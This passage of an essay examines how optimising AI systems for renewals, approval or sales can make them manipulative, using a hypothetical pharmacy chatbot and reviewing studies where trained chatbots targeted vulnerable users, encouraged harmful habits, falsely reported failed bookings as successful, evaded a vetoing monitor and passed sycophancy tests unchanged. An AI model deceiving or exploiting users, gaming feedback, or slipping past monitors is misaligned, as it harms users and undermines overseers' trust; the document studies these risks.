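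More specifically, Carroll and colleagues worry about a system that is trying actions at random and might once do something covert and harmful that its training happens to reward. Calling such an accident manipulation seems too harsh. The pharmacy's procedure suggests a way to tell the two apart. A single guilt appeal that the A/B test eliminates is an accident, but if the test selects the appeal because it gets renewals, the next 10,000 patients do not receive it by accident.

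Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". Accepting this makes little difference, because the message affects the patient in the same way under either name. The choice of word matters more where a rule depends on it, as in the European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act, which referred to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Franklin and colleagues proposed judging purpose by how a system behaves, without asking whether it reasons like a human.

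### Whether the argument condemns most advertising

Advertisers want to know what sells, and few of them care whether an advertisement engages anyone's reasons. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", but an argument that condemns nearly every poster and shop window is probably too broad. Klenk accepts that his account makes very many economic interactions manipulative, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong, so calling them manipulative does not by itself condemn them.

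This reply is consistent, but if manipulation is as common as selling and often harmless, the pharmacy learns very little about whether to stop by finding out that the refill assistant manipulates patients. Klenk himself says that a key challenge is to avoid counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

His own examples suggest that carelessness alone is too broad a criterion. He says that a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past. Yet he counts a politician as manipulative if she wins votes with good arguments about the environment while caring only about the votes. If the marketer chose the poster only because it sold more medicine than the alternatives, the two cases look alike and call for the same judgement.

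A simpler view is that neither manipulates anybody, because the arguments and the poster influence people by informing them. The politician may still be a hypocrite. On this view, whether a message is manipulative depends on how it influences people, and carelessness explains how an organisation can manipulate people without meaning to.

On this view, the argument applies only to advertising that bypasses or exploits people's judgement. Philosophers disagree about how much advertising does this. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising which doesn't inform can be manipulative, while Robert Arrington thought that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power, but he published it in 1997, long before language models could write advertisements and learn from which ones people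 clicked.

### Whether a review procedure counts as caring

The second premise applies only to organisations that select messages by measured effect alone, and many would say they also apply other criteria. Slingshot, for instance, screened its mental health chatbot for safety and sycophancy, and a pharmacist checks some of the refill assistant's messages.

A review matters here only if it would stop a message because it exploits people. The pharmacist is looking for medical errors, so she would strike out the invented statistic about hospital admissions if it turned up in her sample, but she would pass the guilt appeal, which contains no medical claim. The pharmacy is therefore careless about pressure even though it cares about accuracy. Slingshot's sycophancy check comes closer, because excessive agreement can keep people talking without giving them any good reason to. Neither company's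 procedure, as described, would catch everything that works by exploiting people.

A review that did catch such messages would answer the argument, even if the organisation still used a metric to choose among those that passed. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that influencers are negligent unless they would have chosen another method if theirs had not revealed reasons. A pharmacy with an effective veto on messages that don't reveal reasons meets this condition. It need not pick the most enlightening message, but it must be willing to lose renewals. If managers overrule the reviewer whenever a vetoed message scores well, the pharmacy doesn't meet the condition, because it is still choosing messages by their scores.

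### Whether the system is the manipulator and the firm is not

A firm might admit that its chatbot manipulated people but blame the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues discuss AI systems that manipulate people without being designed to, but they insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable those systems become.

Even if the chatbot is a manipulator, that doesn't excuse the pharmacy. If a shop assistant lies to customers because her manager pays her by the sale and never asks how she makes her sales, both have done something wrong. The case against the pharmacy is stronger than the case against the manager, because the pharmacy chose what to count, wrote the instructions and sent the winning message to everybody, and the chatbot couldn't have changed any of those decisions.

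In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, since most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That now looks doubtful, because a language model can explain why someone with high blood pressure should not run out of tablets. If the refill assistant sends guilt appeals instead, it is probably because the pharmacy rewarded it for renewals.

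### How blame depends on foresight

Whether something is manipulation is a separate question from how much anyone is to blame for it. This distinction answers another objection, that dropping intent weakens the accusation of manipulation. People blame those who scheme more than those who blunder, so using one word for both may mean judging the first too leniently or the second too harshly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define even blame without mentioning intention. They observe that people often blame somebody for an outcome the person didn't intend, although they rarely praise anyone for one.

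Criminal law grades fault by what a person wanted, knew or should have known. A similar scale works for manipulation by organisations, from what they intended to what nobody could have foreseen.

#### Intended manipulation

Suppose the pharmacy's marketing director tells the team to make patients feel that they are letting their families down, because guilty people don't stop to ask whether they still need the tablets. The chatbot is then a tool, and the director and the pharmacy are fully responsible. This is true even though the director hopes to prevent strokes, because he has chosen guilt as his means. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt an official.

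Real companies seldom put such instructions in writing. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, came close when he said that its creators knew they were building something to exploit "a vulnerability in human psychology". If they planned to hold people's attention this way, they intended the exploitation as a means.

#### Foreseen but tolerated manipulation

Suppose that nobody ordered the guilt appeal, but a pharmacist reports that it upsets people and that one patient renewed a drug her doctor had told her to stop. The product manager reads the report, looks at the renewal figures and leaves the message in place. She does not want anybody to suffer, but from then on the pharmacy is running the message knowing what it does, and its responsibility is close to that of a firm that planned it.

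She may reply that such cases are rare. But even if each message has only a one in 1,000 chance of pressuring somebody into an unsuitable renewal, and the cases are independent, a pharmacy that sends 10,000 messages has a more than 99.99% chance of doing this to at least one patient. Ashton makes the same general point about automation, that a tiny risk repeated often enough becomes a near certainty.

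Tolerating a foreseen harm is sometimes right. Ashton mentions a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing the fall will injure the child badly, because the fire would be worse. The pharmacy could make a similar defence only if it had no gentler way to prevent the strokes, but it could have sent a plain reminder. A manager who tells her staff not to show her any complaints also counts as tolerating a foreseen harm, since she avoids them because she suspects what she would learn.

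#### Unforeseen but foreseeable manipulation

In the original story, nobody at the pharmacy had thought about guilt, but they could have. Anyone who read the ten best-scoring messages would have noticed it, and Akbulut and colleagues had already shown that guilt was something to look for. Effects that an organisation overlooks but could have noticed are probably the most important category for organisations that mean well.

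Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that blame should not always depend on what somebody actually believed. Their example is a doctor who sincerely thinks a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had in mind if he had read them. They calculate the degree of blame by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done instead:

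degree of blame = increase in the probability of the bad outcome × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number, larger than the cost of any available action, that determines how far cost counts as an excuse, with a larger N making cost matter less. Suppose that sending the winning message unread carries a 90% chance of pressuring at least one patient into an unsuitable renewal, and that reading it first would cut this to 20%, a difference of 0.7. If reading has a cost of 1 and N is 20, the degree of blame is 0.7 × (20 − 1)/20, or about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why "we didn't know" is a weak excuse when finding out would have taken an afternoon.

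It can still be hard to say who should have found out. The provider may have expected the pharmacy to check the messages, the product manager may have relied on the pharmacist, and the pharmacist thought her job was to look for medical errors. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem among fishermen who together exhaust a stock of fish. Holding back alone would have made little difference, so each fisherman's share of the blame is small, and the shares may add up to much less than the blame the fishermen bear as a group. Treated as a single agent, they are almost entirely to blame, because together they could have prevented the loss. How to divide that blame among them remains an open problem.

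This is a good reason to hold the pharmacy responsible as an organisation, even if no employee deserves much blame. The pharmacy should withdraw the message, put things right for patients who renewed unsuitable drugs, and make it somebody's job to check its messages for pressure as well as errors.

#### Unforeseeable manipulation

Suppose finally that the pharmacy does all this and settles on a reminder that ends "Don't leave it too late". Patients in a trial understood it and didn't mind it. A week after the launch, fraudsters in one city start using the same words in fake texts that threaten to cut off people's prescriptions. Patients there get the pharmacy's reminder, panic and renew at once. The message now influences them through a groundless fear, but the pharmacy took reasonable care and is not to blame for the first batch. Once it finds out, it must stop sending the message and let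 patients cancel their renewals.

A pharmacy that had chosen the same wording by looking only at renewals could not have predicted the fraudsters either. But it would already have been careless in choosing that way, and when panic made renewals in that city jump, it would have counted the jump as a success and perhaps sent the message to more people.

Few organisations can now claim that the general danger was unforeseeable. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI systems trained on clicks, watch time or people's approval might learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. A pharmacy can predict that some sentence might exploit its patients, even if it may not be able to predict which one, and it can read the winning messages before sending them out. After the first complaint about a message, it can no longer say it didn't foresee the harm.

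## How optimising a metric teaches an AI system to manipulate

Reading the winning messages would show the pharmacy what it is sending, but not why those messages win. The refill assistant is scored on renewals, so it can raise its score only by changing what patients do, either by telling them something useful or by playing on their feelings. Most proxy metrics in persuasive AI work the same way, because they measure human behaviour such as clicks, purchases, return visits and ratings.

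Exploitative messages can then spread without anybody asking for them:

1. A language model words its messages a little differently each time, so some reminders happen to mention the patient's family or sound slightly disappointed.
2. Patients renew or they don't, and the pharmacy records the result.
3. Retraining, or the next A/B test, makes the kinds of message that came before renewals more common.
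4. The next batch varies around this new starting point, so after several rounds a hint of disappointment can become an open appeal to guilt.

Language models also learn manipulative behaviour from the web pages they are trained on, but optimising a metric can produce it even in a model that had almost none.

### A diagram of the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows what a system would gain by changing. It is a chart with arrows running from causes to effects, and it contains the decisions a system makes, the parts of the world those decisions affect, and the quantity that training rewards, called utility. A small one for the refill assistant has two routes:

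- message → what the patient knows about her supply → renewal → score
- message → how guilty the patient feels → renewal → score

In these diagrams, the message is the decision and the score is the utility. Carroll and colleagues use them to define incentives, following work by Everitt and co-authors. A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if a path from its decision to its utility runs through that thing. The refill assistant has such an incentive over both patients' knowledge and their guilt. Neither the definition nor the pharmacy's dashboard distinguishes between the two.

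A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not act on it. It may have too little data, training or ability to find the rewarded behaviour, or it may settle on another strategy that works fairly well. Its power over people also matters, and a chatbot that writes freely and answers replies has far more ways to influence them than one that can send only a single fixed sentence. The diagrams also depend on who draws them. For example, it isn't obvious that knowledge and guilt belong in separate boxes, since a patient who hears that her daughter is worried about her both learns something and feels some guilt.

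Carroll and colleagues add that a system has more opportunities to manipulate if it is trained to maximise its total reward over many steps, known as a long horizon. A recommender system might get somebody addicted with several hundred videos, but not with one. If training counts the rewards from all of those videos, the system has an incentive to change users early on in ways that make later rewards easier to get.

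Suppose a refill assistant sends patients a worrying message. Some find it off-putting, so renewals fall from the usual 50% to 48% this month, but it leaves patients anxious enough that 55% renew in each of the next eleven months. An assistant scored on one month would drop the message, while one scored on the whole year would keep it, because the average patient would renew 6.53 times instead of 6. A longer scoring period can also benefit patients, because it gives them time to get fed up and leave, which lowers the score.

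### Twenty patients in a thousand

So far the guilt appeal has raised renewals overall. Suppose instead that most patients dislike it. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are susceptible, meaning that they respond to a manipulative message in a way that raises the metric. Both groups renew at 50% after a plain message. After a guilt message, the 20 susceptible patients renew at 90% and the other 980 at 45%.

| Who gets the guilt message | Renewals among the 20 | Renewals among the 980 | All renewals |
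|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 490 | 500 (50.0%) |
| Everybody | 18 | 441 | 459 (45.9%) |
| Only the 20 | 18 | 490 | 508 (50.8%) |

An A/B test can compare whole chatbots, which write differently to different people, as well as single sentences. A chatbot that uses guilt on the 20 patients and is polite to everyone else beats the plain one by eight renewals per thousand patients. If the pharmacy tested only a version that uses guilt on everybody, it might reasonably conclude that guilt doesn't work, because that version loses badly.

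The chatbot does not need to identify the 20 susceptible patients very accurately. Using guilt raises a susceptible patient's chance of renewing by 40 percentage points and lowers anybody else's by five. If *p* is the chance that a given patient is susceptible, guilt increases expected renewals when 40*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in nine. A chatbot that maximised renewals would therefore send guilt messages to a group of patients even if seven out of eight of them were not susceptible.

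The overall gain is very hard to confirm. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each arm of a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

people per arm ≈ 16 × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

Here *r* is the renewal rate and *d* is the difference to be detected. With a rate of 0.5 and a difference of 0.008, the required sample is 16 × 0.25 / 0.000064, or 62,500 people per arm. An audit comparing the two chatbots on 1,000 patients each would have a margin of error of about ±4.4 points, so it would almost certainly miss a difference of 0.8 points. Reading messages might not help much either. A pharmacist who read 50 random messages would have a 36% chance of seeing no guilt message at all, and would probably dismiss a single one as an oddity.

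The product team can adopt the chatbot without confirming the gain. If it keeps whichever version scores higher, it will choose the targeted chatbot about 64% of the time in a test with 1,000 patients per arm. A large company can choose it more reliably because it can test on more people. Meta's email experiment alone reached 5.1 million.

A learning system has another advantage over the auditor because it learns from individual conversations. Among susceptible patients the difference is 40 points, which anyone who knew which patients to compare could detect with about 17 people per arm. Training can identify these patients, while an auditor who looks only at the overall renewal rate has no reason to search for them.

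### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Researchers can test whether training really does find susceptible people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both groups, then repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

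They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool fails to complete | Pretend that the booking succeeded, or put the user off the idea |
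| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting medication | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that hints at the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit said she was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

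The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful replies could please them, but never told the chatbot to give such replies. The original model behaved well in almost every setting, and the method could find better-rated replies only through random variation, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

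#### Finding the 2%

In these first experiments every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", to as little as 2%. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a system might keep from earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful habits in the 2% and gave nearly everybody else appropriate advice.

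Labelling users as gullible makes the task look too easy, so the researchers also tried other cues, with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users labelled gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the chatbot more careful at first.

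In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could only judge users by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. The pharmacy example would lead us to expect mistakes on that scale, because a system that gains a lot from the right targets can still gain overall when it also picks many wrong ones.

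A system's learning probably depends more on the number of susceptible people than on their share. If 2% are susceptible, a small pharmacy might have 20 such patients, but an app with ten million users would have 200,000, which is plenty of examples to learn from.

#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers continued the safety training alongside the training on approval by mixing in standard sets of examples that show models how to behave harmlessly. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.

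They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They gave this model a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harmfulness. In a fourth variant, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no variant worked well everywhere.

In the booking setting, the veto made the chatbot's manipulation subtler. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about whether they really wanted to go. The vetoing model had information showing that the booking had failed and instructions saying that hiding errors was deceptive, yet it let these conversations through. Customers discover a false confirmation when they arrive at the hotel, but those who were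 talked out of a trip may never find out that the software was broken.

The failure in the therapy setting had a different cause. The veto did remove most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained, apparently by extending a pattern beyond anything in the data. A pharmacy that deleted every guilt appeal from its training examples could have the same problem if the remaining slightly reproachful messages kept doing better than the neutral ones.

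#### Evaluations that missed it

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test presents a quiz question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and measures whether the model adopts the wrong answer. In another, the user requests feedback on a poem or an argument that they claim to like or dislike. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences.

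The test scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. This is probably because the test questions contain no sign of a susceptible user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Continued safety training made the scores more misleading, because it improved them but left the therapy chatbot about as harmful as before.

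The researchers also asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the case of a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like the kind of planning that tests for intent are meant to detect, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it, because the instructions had repeatedly asked the model for its deepest motives and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

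The experiments did not support the worry that longer horizons increase harm. Training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, but the training was too unstable for this to be a good test. Short horizons did not protect users, because the simulated users gave their approval before they could experience any harm.

### Competing for customers

A seller has to beat its rivals as well as win customers' approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied whether this competition makes language models less honest. The researchers had two small models write sales pitches based on descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played customers with 20 different personalities, who read two pitches for the same product and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method,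 they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

A sales pitch for a watch case shows how this training could go wrong. The original model's version did not mention the material. After the model was trained on customers' choices, the pitch mentioned the case's "high-quality materials", and after training on their comments as well, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. The product description did not mention silicone, and the models had instructions to be truthful.

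The main result, as El and Zou summarise it, is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Both figures need some unpacking. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model, where an even match would be 50%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two numbers also come from different training methods:

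| Llama model, main set of customers | Gain over an even contest | Deceptive pitches | Relative increase in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2.28% | – |
| Trained on choices | 6.3 points | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Trained on choices and comments | 5.9 points | 2.60% | 14.0% |

Even the matched pair in the last row is weak evidence. El and Zou used another AI model to flag deceptive pitches, and ran this check three times. In two runs, it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the third.

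A repeat of the experiment, which described customers by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, gives stronger evidence. After the same model was trained on choices and comments, its rate of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it. The model won 57.1% of its contests. The judge seems fairly reliable, as it agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches.

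Training can apparently make a model less honest without noticeably increasing the seller's sales. When the other model, Qwen, was trained on choices alone with the main set of customers, the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57.1%, but its sales hardly changed.

El and Zou ran similar contests for votes and for attention on social media. In the contest for votes, Llama was trained on voters' choices and comments, and it gained 4.9 points while producing 26.2% more disinformation. On social media, Qwen gained 7.5 points and produced 188.6% more disinformation, but Llama gained 2.4 points while producing 28.9% less. Competition therefore doesn't always reward falsehood. When it does, honest sellers lose customers to less honest ones and face pressure to copy them, which El and Zou call a race to the bottom.

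### A hidden objective with and without tactics

Both sets of training experiments used simulated people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 233 real participants, who discussed either purchases or emotional problems with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three invented situations. In one, somebody with a budget of $150 was choosing between four fitness trackers. The best was a well-reviewed model at $140. Another had no reviews and could only be pre-ordered from its maker's website.

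Participants rated the four options, talked for at least ten turns with one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and then rated the options again. The neutral chatbot had instructions to help them find the most suitable option. The second had a hidden objective to earn points: 100 if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the best. The third had the same objective plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt, false urgency and made-up evidence.

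| Chatbot | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

A harmful shift means that the participant moved from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another. The hidden objective alone roughly doubled such shifts for purchases and more than tripled them for emotional problems. Adding the list of tactics made no significant difference. But the trial was too small to prove that the tactics are useless. Each figure for purchases rests on only 114 to 120 decisions, so the trial could have missed an advantage of ten points.

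Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the purchase group, 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only an objective mentioned signs of influence in their comments, compared with 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had textbook tactics. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the tactics mainly make a chatbot's manipulation easier to detect.

The manipulation in this trial was deliberate. Sabour and colleagues told both manipulative chatbots to steer users subtly away from the best option while appearing neutral, which no well-meaning pharmacy would do. They also didn't train the chatbots on any metric, and the participants were choosing on behalf of imaginary people with no money at stake. The trial still shows that a capable model can work out for itself how to move people towards a goal that conflicts with their interests. The pharmacy's chatbot could therefore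 use guilt without being told to, if guilt helped it reach the goal the pharmacy had set.

### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to the training experiments is that a language model playing a customer may not behave like one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated users with real purchase outcomes. It warns that a simulator that leaves out people's resistance to sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. A system trained on such a simulator could become pushier than one trained on real buyers. El and Zou accept that real people can also look things up and penalise a seller for inventing facts.

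Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are partly artificial. Their booking tool always fails, and their action-advice users have a good experience after doing something harmful, then rate the chatbot more highly for it. They wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the simulated users need only resemble some real people, because the chatbot learned to exploit a minority as small as 2%. This is a good argument for the therapy setting, since some people clearly like being told that one more cigarette won't hurt. In the booking setting, customers of any kind may reward a false confirmation when they can't see that the booking failed.

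The reply is weaker for sales, where the question is whether manipulation is profitable overall. In the pharmacy example, suppose the guilt message raised renewals among the 20 only from 50% to 52%. If the chatbot also wrongly sent it to eight of the other 980, the losses would cancel the gain.

El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This was close to the result with simulated customers, so the simulation predicted fairly well which pitches people would like. The study did not test whether people liked the deceptive pitches in particular, and participants only stated a preference, without buying anything. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human approval led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and programming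 questions. The models had no information about these outside judges, so a chatbot with information about its users has more to exploit.

Meta's experience with its AI characters also suggests this. Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.

Several studies have repeated this finding with other tasks. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for persuasion alone and found that misaligned behaviour could emerge without any instruction to misbehave, though safeguards reduced it. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) trained agents to bargain for their own gain. They became more deceptive, even though the training did not reward deception and, much like Meta's training of its ad writer, penalised them for drifting too far from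 the original model. These results make it unlikely that the earlier ones were due to a particular training method or set of prompts.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reused and adapted settings from Williams and colleagues, found that safety training can either increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the setting is designed. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked for its sales chatbot will also work for its health-coaching chatbot.

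Commercial training has not measurably increased manipulation in every study. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models in conversations where the company's interests conflicted with the customer's. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase deception, while training for honesty significantly reduced it. The study covered only a few models, had modest amounts of data and again used simulated customers, so it may have missed an effect. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any commercial objective will make a model deceptive, and it suggests that the effect depends on what else the training rewards. The models also differed before this training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often deceived customers when it only had an incentive to, whereas Gemini-2.5-Flash was much more likely to deceive if told to.

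An organisation worried by this could stop learning from its users' reactions and have another AI model judge the replies instead. However, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that although models with access to users' feedback fixed the problems users raised significantly more often than models without it, AI judges frequently failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one. If a patient tells the refill assistant that her doctor has changed her dose, the pharmacy needs the assistant to take the new dose into account, and an AI judge may not be able to tell whether it has.

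## Onboarding through sign-up pages, consent requests and sales conversations

A company can end up with a manipulative sign-up page without training a model on customers' reactions, and even before it has any customers. Language models learn from web pages, many of which contain deceptive patterns, and they may imitate those patterns when they write a new page.

### Deceptive patterns copied from the web

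In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build a page for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice to get better results for the business, in neutral words such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". The researchers excluded people who used loaded language, such as a request to "force" users to sign up.

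Of the 20 first versions, 14 had no deceptive patterns. By the third version, every page had at least one, and the average was five. ChatGPT had added discounts, limited-time messages, glowing testimonials and, in four cases, pre-ticked sign-ups hidden in a longer process. The shop had no customers, so the testimonials were made up. ChatGPT did not warn participants about any of this, and only four of them expressed concern. A smaller check with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the same problem.

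Krauß and colleagues attribute these results to the models' training data. They cite a survey by Mathur and co-authors that found deceptive patterns on at least 11.1% of about 11,000 shopping sites, more often on the popular ones. Human designers also copy successful sites, sometimes without realising that a feature is deceptive. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting*, Lin calls deceptive design an "inherited trait" of AI design tools and proposes auditing 600 generated designs to measure it.

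The clean first versions suggest that the model has learned which tactics go with which goals, rather than copying indiscriminately. It may have learned this from marketing advice as much as from shops. When participants asked for more sales, ChatGPT proposed countdown timers and "only a few left" messages, and explained that these would create a fear of missing out. A shop owner who asks for more sign-ups may therefore get a deceptive page without knowing that deceptive design is a recognised practice.

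### A thousand generated shop components

In a larger study, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write the code for 15 parts of an online shop, such as the search panel, the shopping cart and the membership form. They varied the instructions. Some set out business goals, including more sales and fewer abandoned carts, others set out usability principles, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks, and the rest mentioned nobody's interests. Each model wrote six versions of each part under each type of instruction, 1,080 components in all, and explained its design choices. Trained annotators then looked for deceptive patterns.

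They found at least one in 55.8% of the components. The rate ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in between. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model:

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive pattern |
|---|---|
| Serve business interests | 68.3% |
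| No interests mentioned | 52.5% |
| Serve users' interests | 46.7% |

The increase from business goals was statistically significant, but the reduction from usability principles was not. Usability can work against users, since a brightly coloured "join" button is easy to see but also steers people towards joining.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. The annotators counted 226 cases in which a model used colour to encourage an action, about a fifth of all the patterns they found. Making a button green hardly bypasses anyone's judgement. Other patterns are more serious, including 114 cases of hidden information and 47 attempts to make customers feel loss, mostly when they tried to cancel a membership.

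Deceptive patterns appeared in 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, among the highest rates of any component. One form asked for a name and email address without explaining what the shop would do with them. Another popped up after a customer added something to the cart and had no close button, so the customer had to join or leave the page. The annotators relied partly on the models' descriptions of when a form would appear. The second form would not force anyone to join if a developer put it on an ordinary membership page.

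The evidence that models copy existing shops is circumstantial, because the deceptive patterns in the study's AI-generated components differ from those on human-designed sites. In Mathur's survey of human-designed sites, 91.0% of the deceptive patterns relied on social pressure or common biases, as false scarcity does. The figure for the AI-generated components was 14.0%, and most of their patterns involved visual emphasis or missing information. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a cart or search panel on its own has little room for testimonials. Neither study tested imitation directly by training the same model with and without deceptive pages and comparing its designs.

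Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with better instructions, using six of the components and two of the models. With no interests mentioned, 54.2% of the components the models produced had deceptive patterns. Telling the models to avoid deceptive designs reduced this only to 48.6%, and giving them a definition of deception reduced it to 45.8%. Giving them a list of twelve human values, including privacy, autonomy and informed consent, produced the lowest rate, 38.9%, though the differences between the instructions were not statistically significant overall. With the list, the number of deceptive components from Gemini halved from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

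### How small tests build a deceptive page

Companies usually start testing a page once it is live. Narayanan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dark Patterns* that designers who focus too heavily on A/B tests can unintentionally create deceptive patterns. For instance, if a smaller "Sponsored" label gets more clicks on an advertisement, the test will favour the smaller label, even though some of the extra clicks come from people who didn't notice it was an advertisement.

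A series of such tests can go further than any single one. Suppose the pharmacy offers a delivery membership that is free for a month and then costs $5 a month. The original page shows the price above two equal buttons, "Start membership" and "No thanks". Over a year, the team makes four changes, each of which wins its test:

| Change | The team's reason | Gain in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The button for joining turns orange | It is easier to find | 4% |
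| "No thanks" becomes a small grey link | The page looks tidier | 5% |
| The price moves below the buttons | The buttons fit on a phone screen | 6% |
| "Start membership" becomes "Get free delivery" | It tells people the benefit | 8% |

Together the changes raise sign-ups by about 25% (1.04 × 1.05 × 1.06 × 1.08 ≈ 1.25), but they also turn an honest page into a deceptive one. A patient who only wants her tablets now sees a large orange button offering free delivery, and may miss both the price and the way to refuse. The label "Get free delivery" would have been reasonable on the original page, because the price was directly above it. The team compares each new page only with the previous winner, so nobody has to approve the whole change at once.

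Narayanan and colleagues recommend adding a measure of long-term effects, such as how many users stay. That would help with the advertising label if people who feel tricked leave the site. It could make matters worse for a subscription, because people who don't know they have joined have no reason to cancel and would look like loyal members. The pharmacy would learn more by comparing the final page with the original and asking new members what they had agreed to.

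### The Amazon Prime case

Staff at Amazon noticed that customers were joining its subscription service, Prime, by mistake, and a long dispute followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023. The web pages in the case were not written by AI, but the case produced an unusually detailed record of how a company handled a metric and the warnings about it.

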